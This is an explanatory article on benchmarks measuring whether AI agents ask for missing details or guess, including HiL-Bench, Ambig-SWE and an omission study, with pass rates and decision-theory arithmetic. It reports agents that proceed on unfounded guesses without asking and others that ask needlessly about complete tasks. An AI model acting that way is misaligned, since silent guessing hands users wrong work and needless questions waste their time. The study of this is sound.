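# Judgment gaps in frontier models: how agents perform when they must decide whether to ask for missing information

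## Why a missing detail forces a choice between asking and guessing

An AI agent is a language model that carries out an instruction by taking an action, such as running a database query or editing a file, reading the result, and choosing the next action until it submits its work. Instructions from people often leave something out, and the agent must then either ask somebody about it or guess. Several research groups now measure how well agents make that decision. The main test is HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026. The best agent passed 24% of its tasks at first, and about 80% by 5 December 2026.

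*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a database task that requires a count of "quick pit stops". Neither the request nor the database specifies how quick a stop has to be. The agent can look further by reading the table descriptions, searching the notes on business terms, or running a trial query to see how long stops usually take. It can guess, for example by counting all stops under 25 seconds, the fastest tenth, or all stops faster than the season's average. These are all sensible readings, but they give different counts. Or it can ask the person who wants the number. The agent should look further first, since that takes up no one else's time. But if the threshold isn't in any table or note, more looking only delays the choice between guessing and asking.

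A task is underspecified when its description omits, blurs or contradicts something that a correct solution needs. The pit-stop query is underspecified because it omits a value. Other HiL-Bench tasks are vague, such as one that doesn't define which countries count as "the Middle East", or contradictory, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that then names southern ones.

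Whether an agent can ask for a missing detail depends on its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs its actions. The same model may behave quite differently depending on whether its harness provides a way to contact a person. Researchers usually group their results by model family, a developer's line of related models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

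### Three versions of the same task

An agent's results vary from run to run, so testers give it each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k independent runs. If an agent tries ten tasks three times each, and solves four tasks every time, two tasks once, and four tasks never, its pass@3 is 60% (6 of 10 tasks), although only 47% of its runs succeeded (14 of 30).

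An agent that picks its pit-stop threshold at random from five candidates on each run has a 20% chance of being right on one run and a 49% chance of being right at least once in three (1 − 0.8³). A test that reports pass@3 therefore has to withhold details that are very hard to guess by chance.

Testers measure how much the missing detail hurts performance by running the same task under three conditions. In the full-information condition, the agent gets every answer at the start, including the threshold for "quick". In the no-tool condition, the threshold is missing and the agent can't ask anyone for it. In the with-tool condition, the threshold is also missing, but the agent can use a tool to question a person, or a program simulating one, and can get the answer by asking the right question.

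The judgment gap is the full-information pass rate minus the with-tool pass rate. An agent that passes 90% of tasks with everything supplied and 40% when it must decide whether to ask has a judgment gap of 50 percentage points. The no-tool pass rate isn't part of this calculation, but it helps show whether the tasks depend on the missing details. If the agent passes half the tasks with nobody to ask, the omissions in those tasks were harmless or the agent could work around them. A no-tool pass rate near zero means the missing details block the work.

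Calling the difference in pass rates a "judgment gap" slightly overstates what it shows. An agent can lose the same point because it never notices the missing detail, notices it but guesses anyway, asks too vaguely to get the answer, or gets the answer but doesn't use it. Only some of these are failures to judge when to ask, and pass rates alone don't separate them.

### When a question is worth its cost

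Asking about every missing detail would be no better than always guessing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of long tasks with details removed, describes how questions interrupt the person, delay the work, and reduce trust when they pile up. An agent needs a way to weigh these drawbacks against the risk of a wrong guess.

Since the 1960s, decision theory has measured the value of information by how much it is expected to improve the decision that follows. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a procedure for language-model agents. The agent first estimates how well its best action would do given what it knows now. For each question it might ask, it then considers the possible answers, estimates how well its best action would do after each, and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's value is this average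 minus the first estimate. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and if no question's value exceeds that burden, it acts.

For a single missing detail the procedure shrinks to one line. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong result, and c the cost of a question, with L and c in the same units. Guessing costs nothing with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × L. Asking costs c for certain and, if the answer is correct and settles the matter, nothing more. So the agent should ask when

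(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose the agent gives its preferred threshold a 70% chance of being right, a wrong count would cause the user 60 minutes of rework, and a question takes 5 minutes. Guessing would lead to 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework on average, so asking saves an average of 13 minutes. Guessing is better only if the agent is more than about 92% sure of its threshold (1 − 5/60), so even an agent that is 90% sure should ask.

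Suppose instead that the missing detail is the heading of the output column, which takes two minutes to fix if it's wrong. If the agent is again 70% confident, guessing wastes an average of 0.6 minutes, so a five-minute question isn't worthwhile. The agent should ask about the threshold but guess the heading, and asking about both or neither would be a mistake.

The rule assumes that the answer is reliable. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that learn a user's preferences, proves that when the answer may be wrong and there are two options, the agent should ask only if its own chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. In minutes, a 10% chance of a wrong answer raises the expected loss from asking about the threshold from 5 to 11 minutes, which is still less than the 18 minutes expected from guessing. At 25%, the expected loss from asking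 is 20 minutes, so the agent does better to guess.

It also assumes that the answer arrives in time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing detail at fixed points in a run, without waiting for them to ask. On a set of short tool-use tasks with unclear goals, pass@3 was 0.78 if the detail came a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at 30%, and 0.39 at 70%, about the same as if it never came (0.40). When the missing detail was a data source, an answer at the 90% mark left agents worse off than no answer at all (0.25 against 0.33). These figures are rough, because each comes from only 5 to 28 pairings of task and model. Gulati and colleagues argue that later answers help less because an answer can improve only the part of the work that does not yet depend on the guess. If four fifths of the pit-stop analysis already rests on the wrong threshold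 and can't be undone, the answer is worth at most a fifth of 18 minutes, or 3.6 minutes, which is too little to justify asking.

The rule's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the rule is difficult to apply because the agent has to estimate p and L itself, and the estimate of p comes from the same model whose guess is in doubt. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. But the experimenters had fixed the stakes in advance (a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal), and agents aren't given such numbers in ordinary work. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant with a similar rule also completed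 more tasks with fewer questions than the alternatives.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), by contrast, found that a value-of-information rule did worse than simply giving agents a fixed budget of interruptions. With the same budget, the two asked about equally often, but the rule's questions had a judged value 8.8 points lower, and its overall reward was 4.5 points lower. The comparison covers three GPT models and one setting of the rule, which the experimenters had adapted from its original use. Still, it suggests that a sound formula can do worse than a crude limit on interruptions when the formula relies on poor estimates.

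### Why pass/fail grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks for coding agents don't make them choose between asking and guessing. SWE-bench, a widely used one, gives the agent a reported fault in real software and passes the repair if it satisfies a set of automatic tests. Trinh and colleagues class it among the benchmarks with full specifications. When the specification is complete, an agent inclined to ask about gaps behaves the same as one inclined to guess. If a detail is left out by accident, the grader still checks only the finished work. Suppose "quick" means under 25 seconds, but the task doesn't say so. An agent that asks and an agent that guesses 25 submit the same query and get the same mark, though only the first has grounds for its answer.

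*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the confident falsehoods that language models produce, argues that pass/fail grading favours guessing. Under this grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer, an "I don't know" or a request for clarification earns 0. A guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero, so declining to answer is never the best policy, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including SWE-bench, grade this way, so developers who tune models to do well on them are tuning the models to guess.

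Ordinary pass/fail grading has no penalty for wrong answers. The proposed remedy is to state one in the instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points from answering and should say "I don't know". The same calculation applies to deciding whether to ask. In the pit-stop example, a right guess saves 5 minutes compared with asking and a wrong guess loses 55. The loss is 11 times the gain, which is equivalent to a penalty of 11 points, so guessing is better than asking only when the agent is more than about 92% confident.

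This may not fully explain why agents fail to ask. Kalai and colleagues prove which policy scores best, but they don't show that training instilled it. They also set aside cases where the right answer depends on context outside the prompt, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means land lines. The missing pit-stop threshold is one of these cases. Asking also differs from answering "I don't know," which ends the attempt with a score of zero. In the with-tool condition, a question can bring the answer that leads to a pass, so an agent that guesses loses points under the test's own scoring. If grading is to blame, the more likely explanation is that the model learned from tests where nobody could answer questions to proceed without asking, and still does so even when asking is possible.

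### Research on clarifying questions before agents

Research on when machines should ask questions predates agents. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) collected about 77,000 posts from technical help forums, each with a clarifying question that a reader had asked. It trained a model to rank candidate questions by how much their answers would improve the post on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability. For someone who needs help with an Ubuntu computer, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, but one about the make of the wifi card is not, because the answer is unlikely to matter. Experts seldom agreed on the best question, though they agreed fairly well on which ones were acceptable. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that over half of a sample of Google search questions had more than one defensible answer. Its systems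 listed every answer with a reworded question to match, rather than asking what the user meant. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) set up a public challenge, ClariQ, that separated when to ask from what to ask. Entrants scored each request from 1 to 4 for how much it needed clarification, then picked a question from a bank. In a second stage, with human users, the systems had to decide when to ask.

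Large language models were poor at the first step, noticing that something is missing. In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) had models sort about 12,000 queries into ambiguous and clear. The ChatGPT of the time averaged 54%, little better than chance, and smaller models called nearly everything ambiguous. ChatGPT did worst on requests that contradicted themselves, most of which it classed as clear. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its training pushed it to answer whatever it received. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) removed one necessary fact from logic, planning and school mathematics problems, then had models choose from a list the question that would make each problem solvable. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the model would need to ask how many she had at the start to work out how many are left. The best models scored above 90% on the mathematics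 but never above 50% on logic or planning. When Li and colleagues counted only problems that a model could solve in some complete version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's planning score rose from 47% to 54%, but its logic score stayed at 37%. The logic score didn't change because the model had passed this filter on all 1,150 logic problems, which is easier when the only possible answers are true and false. Still, being able to solve a complete problem didn't guarantee that a model could identify what was missing from an incomplete one.

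This work did not test gaps that appear only after a task has begun. QuestBench presents the whole problem at the start, and CLAMBER presents the whole query. AmbigQA is a partial exception because Min and colleagues noticed that many ambiguities show up only after a search through Wikipedia, but their systems had no one to ask. Pu and colleagues add that asking a question in AmbigQA and ClariQ has almost no downside, whereas an agent halfway through a long job has to stop work to ask.

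Trinh and colleagues measured how much agents learn about missing details by doing the work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the HiL-Bench database tasks with a person to ask but no way to inspect the database, run a query or read the business notes. Its questions resolved 11% of the missing, vague or contradictory details, down from 61% when it had those tools. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which a careful reader can often find in the request itself. This is one model on one kind of task, but the pit-stop query suggests why the drop was so large. "Quick" looks like an ordinary word until the agent has searched the database for a definition and found none.

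## Two earlier tests: software tasks with details removed

Before HiL-Bench, two research groups removed details from the descriptions of tasks that agents could often complete, then measured how much worse the agents did. One group used bug reports. The other used long office, coding and tool-use tasks, and also checked whether each missing detail mattered.

### Turning complete bug reports into incomplete ones

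Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, built the benchmark Ambig-SWE from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench fault reports, or issues, already screened to remove unclear ones. They had the language model GPT-4o summarise each issue so that a coding agent would understand the general problem but not be able to solve it. The summaries kept about 18% of the original words on average. One summary describes a method that fails on a certain kind of input that a similar method accepts, but doesn't name the failing method.

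GPT-4o also simulates the user who reported the fault. It has the full issue, the developers' discussion of it, and a list of the files that need changing. If a question goes beyond this material, GPT-4o replies that it doesn't have the information.

The agent gets the full issue in the full-information condition and only the summary in the no-tool condition. In the third condition, the agent gets the summary and must question the simulated user before starting work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues made the questions compulsory because agents otherwise rarely asked any. This condition therefore tests how well agents ask questions and use the answers. A separate experiment tests whether they choose to ask.

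The first version of the paper, from February 2025, tested four models released in 2024. A later version added Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, both from 2025.

### Noticing that something is missing

In the detection experiment, each agent received either a full issue or a summary, and the researchers recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. They tried three sets of instructions. The neutral version told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. The moderate version told it to check for missing information first, and to skip questions only if it was absolutely sure it had everything. The strong version added that its success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter. When the instructions didn't mention questions, agents almost never asked any.

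The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of summaries the agent asked about, and the second is the percentage of full issues it asked about unnecessarily.

| Model and release date | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Qwen 3 Coder (2025) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (October 2024) | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
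| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |

Llama asked about full issues as often as it asked about summaries. Stronger instructions made it ask more, but no more selectively. When the instructions changed from neutral to moderate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from asking about 19% of summaries to 91%, but it then also asked about a quarter of the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 did best under the strong instructions, asking about more of the summaries and fewer of the full issues, and was right 89% of the time overall. Both Sonnet models could evidently recognise many gaps they didn't ask about under the neutral instructions, so not asking looks more like a habit than an inability to see what was missing. Qwen never asked, so its results don't show whether it noticed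 any gaps. DeepSeek asked less the more strongly it was encouraged to ask, and nobody has explained why.

This is an easy test of detection. The summaries are so much shorter than the issues that an agent could do well by asking whenever the text is brief. The count of unnecessary questions also assumes that the full issues are complete. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, even though those prompts were written from scratch and reviewed. In two of these tasks, the prompt had two sensible readings and the official solution followed one. If SWE-bench Verified has similar gaps, some of the questions counted as unnecessary were reasonable.

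### Asking a useful question and using the answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured the quality of an agent's questions by how much it learned from the answers. They converted the summary alone, and the summary plus the answers, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated the distance between the two. Qwen 3 Coder had the largest distance (0.179) but asked six questions on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same distance (0.171) with four. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 had distances of about 0.136 with three or four questions each, and Llama had a distance of 0.101 with between two and three.

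On a task about a fault in a component called InheritDocstrings, Llama asked the user about "known workarounds or temporary fixes", which the user knew nothing about. Haiku asked where the component was and got the name of the file. The two Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, sometimes about things they could have found in the code.

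The distance is a crude measure because an irrelevant fact can increase it as much as the fact the agent needs. When the researchers instead measured how close each agent came to the full issue, the models hardly differed. The researchers attribute this to links, formatting and chat in the original issues that an agent asking good questions would have no reason to recover.

Repair rates show whether agents used the answers. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 3.5 fixed 26.8%, each about 80% of its rate with the full issue. DeepSeek fixed roughly 7% and Llama 5%, or 59% and 54% of their full-information rates. Sonnet and Haiku learned about the same amount from their questions, but Sonnet fixed more issues, and the researchers infer that models differ in how well they use information. Sonnet may simply be better at repairing code, though, since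 both models recovered about the same share of their full-information rates. The paper's repair rates for Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder are inconsistent, but answers significantly improved both models' results, which still fell significantly short of those with the full issue.

The simulated user also had information about which files to change, so it could give help that the full issue didn't contain. When Sonnet 3.5 got a file location, it fixed 60% of issues, compared with 38% when it didn't. The two groups of issues may differ in other ways, but some of the benefit of asking probably came from this extra help.

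*Ask or Assume* (2026) used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of underspecified tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while a single agent solved 61.2%. Both used the same model, so at least part of the single agent's shortfall came from how its work was organised.

### Harmless and outcome-changing omissions

Sometimes an agent is right not to ask. One of the Ambig-SWE summaries, about how a program should interpret two-digit years, left out a detail that Qwen 3 Coder turned out not to need. The model relied on background knowledge of internet standards, assumed that the program's cutoff was wrong, and produced a correct fix without asking.

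Pu and colleagues designed their February 2026 study to identify such cases. They drew tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of code repairs. They kept only tasks that agents could already complete, or mostly complete, so that later failures would reflect the missing details. A language model then divided each task description into pieces of information and sorted them into four types: the goal, the constraints on how to reach it, the inputs, and the background context.

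One task is to prepare a payroll. In the full description, the agent must open a folder, use the April attendance file and a PDF of salary rates to calculate each employee's total earnings, and create a spreadsheet named april-payroll.xlsx with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The reduced description still names both files and the spreadsheet but omits the calculation. The study's example of a good question is "What calculation should I perform with the attendance and salary data?" Pu and colleagues give "What file?" as an example of a vague question. It would also be unnecessary here, because the description still names the files.

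Even the good question may not be worth asking, because the calculation is fairly obvious from a column headed "Total Earnings", a file of attendance records and a list of pay rates. Another version of the task instead removes the name of the attendance file, which an agent might find by looking in the folder.

The language model estimates these differences before anyone runs the task. It scores each piece of information as 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly the task would suffer if the agent got this detail wrong) and for guessability (how easily the agent could work it out). The priority for removal is

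criticality × (1 − guessability).

The attendance file has a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0.5, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A required name for the output file also has a criticality of 1, but its guessability is 0 because nothing in the folder would reveal it, so its priority is 1.

The researchers used these scores only to select candidates. To find out whether an omission matters, they ran agents on each reduced task, usually three times, with nobody to ask. An omission is "outcome-critical" if every run fails and the runs end in different states, "divergent" if some runs succeed but the results vary, and "benign" if the agent reliably succeeds. They discarded a task if all the runs reached the same result and that result properly answered the reduced description. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes a complete but different request once the ages are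 removed. The final set has 285 reduced tasks.

Testing omissions this way is better than having someone judge the wording, but three runs is a small sample. An agent choosing among five pit-stop thresholds at random would fail all three runs about half the time, so some omissions that count as outcome-critical are only hard to guess. The result also depends on the model. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with outcome-critical omissions, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

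According to the study's code repository, the ideal agent asks about outcome-critical omissions and proceeds without asking about divergent or benign ones. This advice is questionable for divergent omissions. With the same time losses as in the pit-stop example, an agent that succeeds in one run out of three loses an average of 40 minutes by guessing and only 5 by asking.

### Pass rates with and without questions

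Pu and colleagues tested five models released between September and December 2025. The instructions told the agents that information might be missing and that they could use a tool to ask the user about it, but let them decide whether to ask. The pass rates in the table are pass@3, and the last column counts only runs in which the agent asked a question.

| Benchmark | Model | Full-information (%) | No-tool (%) | With-tool (%) | Runs with a question (%) | Questions per such run |
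|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 | 1.10 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 | 1.11 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 | 1.73 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 | 1.06 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 | 1.05 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 48 | 1.30 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 79 | 1.18 |
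| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87 | 1.81 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 18 | 1.06 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 32 | 1.09 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 | 1.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 | 1.18 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12 | 1.89 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

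The judgment gap is easiest to calculate on MCP-Atlas, where each reduced task comes from a different original. It ranges from 16 points for Sonnet 4.5 to 28 for the two Gemini models, though another table in the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro a with-tool score of 77%, which would make its gap 23. These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because Pu and colleagues chose only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three runs. These three models therefore score 100% on the complete tasks by construction, but they would probably fail a few if they tried them again.

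Nearly all the benefit of asking came from tasks with outcome-critical omissions. On the MCP-Atlas tasks of this kind, the five models scored between 8% and 14% without the tool for asking questions and between 52% and 76% with it. Where the omission was benign, they scored at least 90% without the tool and at least 85% with it. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every run, so it must have asked about most of the benign omissions too, with no visible benefit.

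Chance could account for several points of GPT-5.2's rise from 69% to 91% on SWE-Bench Pro, apparently the best recovery in the study. Without the tool, GPT-5.2 scored 0% on the outcome-critical tasks and 100% on the divergent and benign ones. It would get these scores if the researchers had used its own runs to classify the omissions. The outcome-critical group would then include some tasks that GPT-5.2 had failed through bad luck, and it would do better on those in new runs even without asking. Gemini 3 Flash's scores in the three groups also differed by 4 to 9 points between the no-tool and with-tool conditions, although it never asked a question on this benchmark.

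Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its MCP-Atlas runs but only 11% of its SWE-Bench Pro runs. Some of the omissions in the coding tasks didn't affect its results, but it still failed about half of the tasks with outcome-critical omissions, even though it had a tool for asking. Qwen 3 Coder behaved similarly in Ambig-SWE. Even when told to ask, it often went straight to the repair until the researchers added a stage in which it could only ask questions. Both cases suggest that models have learned to treat bug reports as work to do without help. The evidence from Sonnet is weaker, because Pu and colleagues used a different harness for each benchmark, which may have affected how often it asked. *AM-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing full and underspecified versions of the same tasks across several models and harnesses.

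A language model also looked for faults in the MCP-Atlas runs that included a question. It found poorly formed questions in 45% of these runs for Gemini 3 Flash and 97% for GPT-5.2, mostly because the agents combined several questions into one. Combined questions may annoy a person but can still get a useful answer. Agents failed to use the answer properly in 7% to 15% of the runs and misunderstood it in 8% to 30%. Since these runs all include a question, they don't show how often an agent failed to notice a gap.

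### Counting the cost of an interruption

Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the increase in the pass rate by the total number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07. The measure counts every question equally, whether it takes the user five seconds or an hour to answer.

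In a further experiment, Pu and colleagues varied what Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. One version of the instructions described a supervisor sitting with the agent, ready to answer questions. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, Sonnet asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. The rate was highest for outcome-critical omissions with the supervisor (0.99 questions per run) and lowest for benign omissions with the executive (0.22). Sonnet therefore asked more when the user was available and when the missing detail mattered more.

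The agent completed 56% of the steps that the graders checked with the executive and 65% with the supervisor. The average gain per question was larger with the executive, at 0.13 points against 0.09. The agent asked the supervisor about 0.47 more questions per run, which would take 2.4 minutes at five minutes each. If failing the whole task wastes 60 minutes and partial failure wastes proportionally less, the extra nine percentage points save about 5.3 minutes. Under these assumptions, the agent should ask more questions, even though each one helps less on average. The study leaves the question of how to value the user's time to later work.

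### Whether the gap shows in the prompt

Both studies remove information from the written request, but the agent may not be able to see the gap by reading it. Large gaps seem to be easier to notice. On MCP-Atlas, four of the five models scored higher with the tool when the description lacked two pieces of information than when it lacked one. Opus 4.5, for example, scored 81% with two missing and 74% with one. The two groups contain different tasks, so this is only suggestive.

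Agents may be more likely to miss a gap when vague wording replaces a detail than when the detail is deleted. In a trial on TheAgentCompany tasks with nobody to ask, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of tasks when details were deleted and 19% when they were replaced with phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues think agents make confident assumptions about vague phrases but can notice when a phrase is missing. Their main results use only deletions, so those results may make detection look easier than it is with the vague requests people often write.

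The Ambig-SWE detection test covers only the first three turns, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents that didn't ask early rarely asked later. The test can show whether an agent recognises a bug report that obviously lacks detail. It would miss an agent that spends ten turns reading the code, finds two possible fixes, and only then realises it needs to ask.

Pu and colleagues let their agents ask at any point in the task, and their trial runs show whether an omission affects the result, but not when the agent could first have noticed it. When the payroll request omits the name of the attendance file, the gap is there from the start, but whether it matters depends on what is in the folder. If the folder contains one attendance file, the agent can use it. If it contains two files for April with different hours, only the user can say which to use, and the agent could not have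 known from the request that it would need to ask. HiL-Bench includes many gaps that surface only during the work.

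## How HiL-Bench tests whether an agent asks

HiL-Bench takes tasks that agents can already do, removes or muddles a few details, and gives the agent somebody to ask. Trinh and colleagues drew half of its 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the code-repair benchmark that Pu and colleagues also used. In these tasks, the agent must change a large real codebase so that it passes hidden tests. Trinh and colleagues avoided the older SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems. The other half came from BIRD, where the agent answers a plain-English question by writing an SQL database query. Each question comes with a database, descriptions of its tables and columns, and a searchable store of business notes. From both benchmarks, Trinh and colleagues chose tasks on which top models reach a pass@3 of about 85% with full information, so that failures on the altered tasks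 would be unlikely to reflect a lack of skill.

Both sources have accidental gaps. In its July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and some tests require details that the prompt never mentions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in an official subset of BIRD. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the official query also counts kindergarten.

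Neither audit covers the altered tasks in HiL-Bench, and Scale's admission tests should remove any task that agents fail even with every answer supplied. Any remaining faults would mostly lower the score for an agent's questions. For example, an agent that asked whether to count kindergarten would have noticed a real problem, but it would be told "irrelevant question" if no annotator had recorded that problem as a blocker.

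### Inserting the blockers

Trained annotators who knew the field rewrote each task to contain three to five blockers. They could change the request or what the agent finds later, such as code, database contents, column descriptions or business notes. The result had to read like a real engineering ticket or data request. Trinh and colleagues therefore banned placeholders such as "TODO" and trivial matters such as whether an error message needs a warning emoji.

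The finished benchmark has 1,131 blockers, or about 3.8 per task, with 533 in the software tasks and 598 in the SQL tasks. Scale has published 200 of the tasks and keeps the other 100 private.

| Type of blocker | Share | Software example | SQL example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The program must warn users about an outdated interface, but nothing gives the version number or the form of the message | The request asks for "overcrowded" schools, and the database has no definition of the word |
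| Ambiguous request | 36% | The program must handle one part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it, standardising it or leaving it to another component | "Dominance rating" could refer to several numeric columns |
| Contradictory information | 22% | One line says to preserve attribution in referral links, and another says to sanitise the links | The patients must be both middle-aged and geriatric |

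The types are not clearly separated. The paper lists one software task as ambiguous, but two of its requirements seem to contradict each other. Under one, changes to a default country must update the screen, while under the other, the program should ignore most such changes once the component has loaded. The paper classifies 31% of the software blockers as contradictions, but only 13% of the SQL ones.

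Each blocker had to meet seven criteria, and annotators rejected any that failed one:

- Realism: the gap could plausibly come up in real engineering or data work. An arbitrarily renamed standard function would fail.
- Non-contrivance: the gap grows out of the existing task. It can't be a requirement that no reasonable engineer would think to consider.
- Criticality: a solution that ignores the gap is wrong or unusable, and a little polish wouldn't fix it.
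- Objectivity: the gap has one exact answer. "Use |via| with no spaces" qualifies, but "Use an appropriate separator" doesn't.
- Vast search space: the agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying options within its allotted steps. A precise timeout in milliseconds qualifies. Three retries or port 8080 don't, because experienced developers would guess them.
- No contamination: nothing the agent can read reveals the answer.
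- Independence: the answer to one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another.

The search-space rule is weaker than its name suggests, because an ambiguous or contradictory blocker passes if it has several plausible readings and there is no basis for choosing between them. Some contradictions have only two sides, so an agent that picks one at random is right half the time.

Putting several independent blockers in each task makes up for this. The 49% chance of guessing the pit-stop threshold within three runs falls to 2.4% if the task has three such blockers and the agent must guess all of them correctly in the same run. With three two-sided blockers, the chance is 33%, so the benchmark still needs a separate check for lucky guesses.

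The same arithmetic lowers the scores of agents that ask. An agent with an 80% chance of settling each of four blockers settles all four in only 41% of runs (0.8⁴), even though most of its questions are good. Pass@3 reduces this effect because only one of three runs has to be complete. It would be 79% if the runs were independent and the agent made no other mistakes. Runs of the same model probably aren't independent, because a model that overlooks a vague word once is likely to overlook it again.

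### Checks before a task is admitted

Each task went through five or six rounds of human review by auditors who hadn't written it. Automated checks confirmed that the reference solution passes its own tests and that the code's change history is hidden, so the agent can't look up the original answer. For SQL tasks, they also confirmed that the reference query returns at least one result, because otherwise any wrong query that found nothing would pass.

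Two further tests used agents. The first, which Trinh and colleagues call necessity, requires that reference models pass the task at most 5% of the time when they have nobody to ask. The second, sufficiency, requires that at least one model have a high pass rate once it has every answer. The benchmark's web page sets this threshold at 85%, while the paper says the rate must approach 90%. When the 5% limit is applied to a single task, even one pass in fewer than 20 runs exceeds it.

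The necessity test excludes most of what Pu and colleagues called benign and divergent omissions, which agents can sometimes work around. This makes failures easier to interpret, since an agent that doesn't ask will almost certainly fail. The near-zero pass rates without the tool were a requirement for including tasks, not a discovery about agents. The test also depends on the models used to run it, since a later model with better background knowledge might guess some answers that the reference models couldn't. Only a new run without the tool would show this.

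The sufficiency test is less strict because only one capable model has to solve the task when given all the missing information. Another model may fail with the same information because it can't write the code, so the judgment gap compares each model's score with its own full-information score.

Scale could arrange this much human review because such work is its business. Scale AI (2026) calls itself one of the world's leading suppliers of training data for AI models. According to the encyclopedia article *Scale AI*, the company also released a platform in April 2025 that tests models and flags where more training data would improve them. Scale therefore benefits if developers believe their models have a weakness that training can fix. In the launch post *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe failure to ask as "a training problem, not a capability problem" and end with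 an offer to match readers' projects with Scale's experts.

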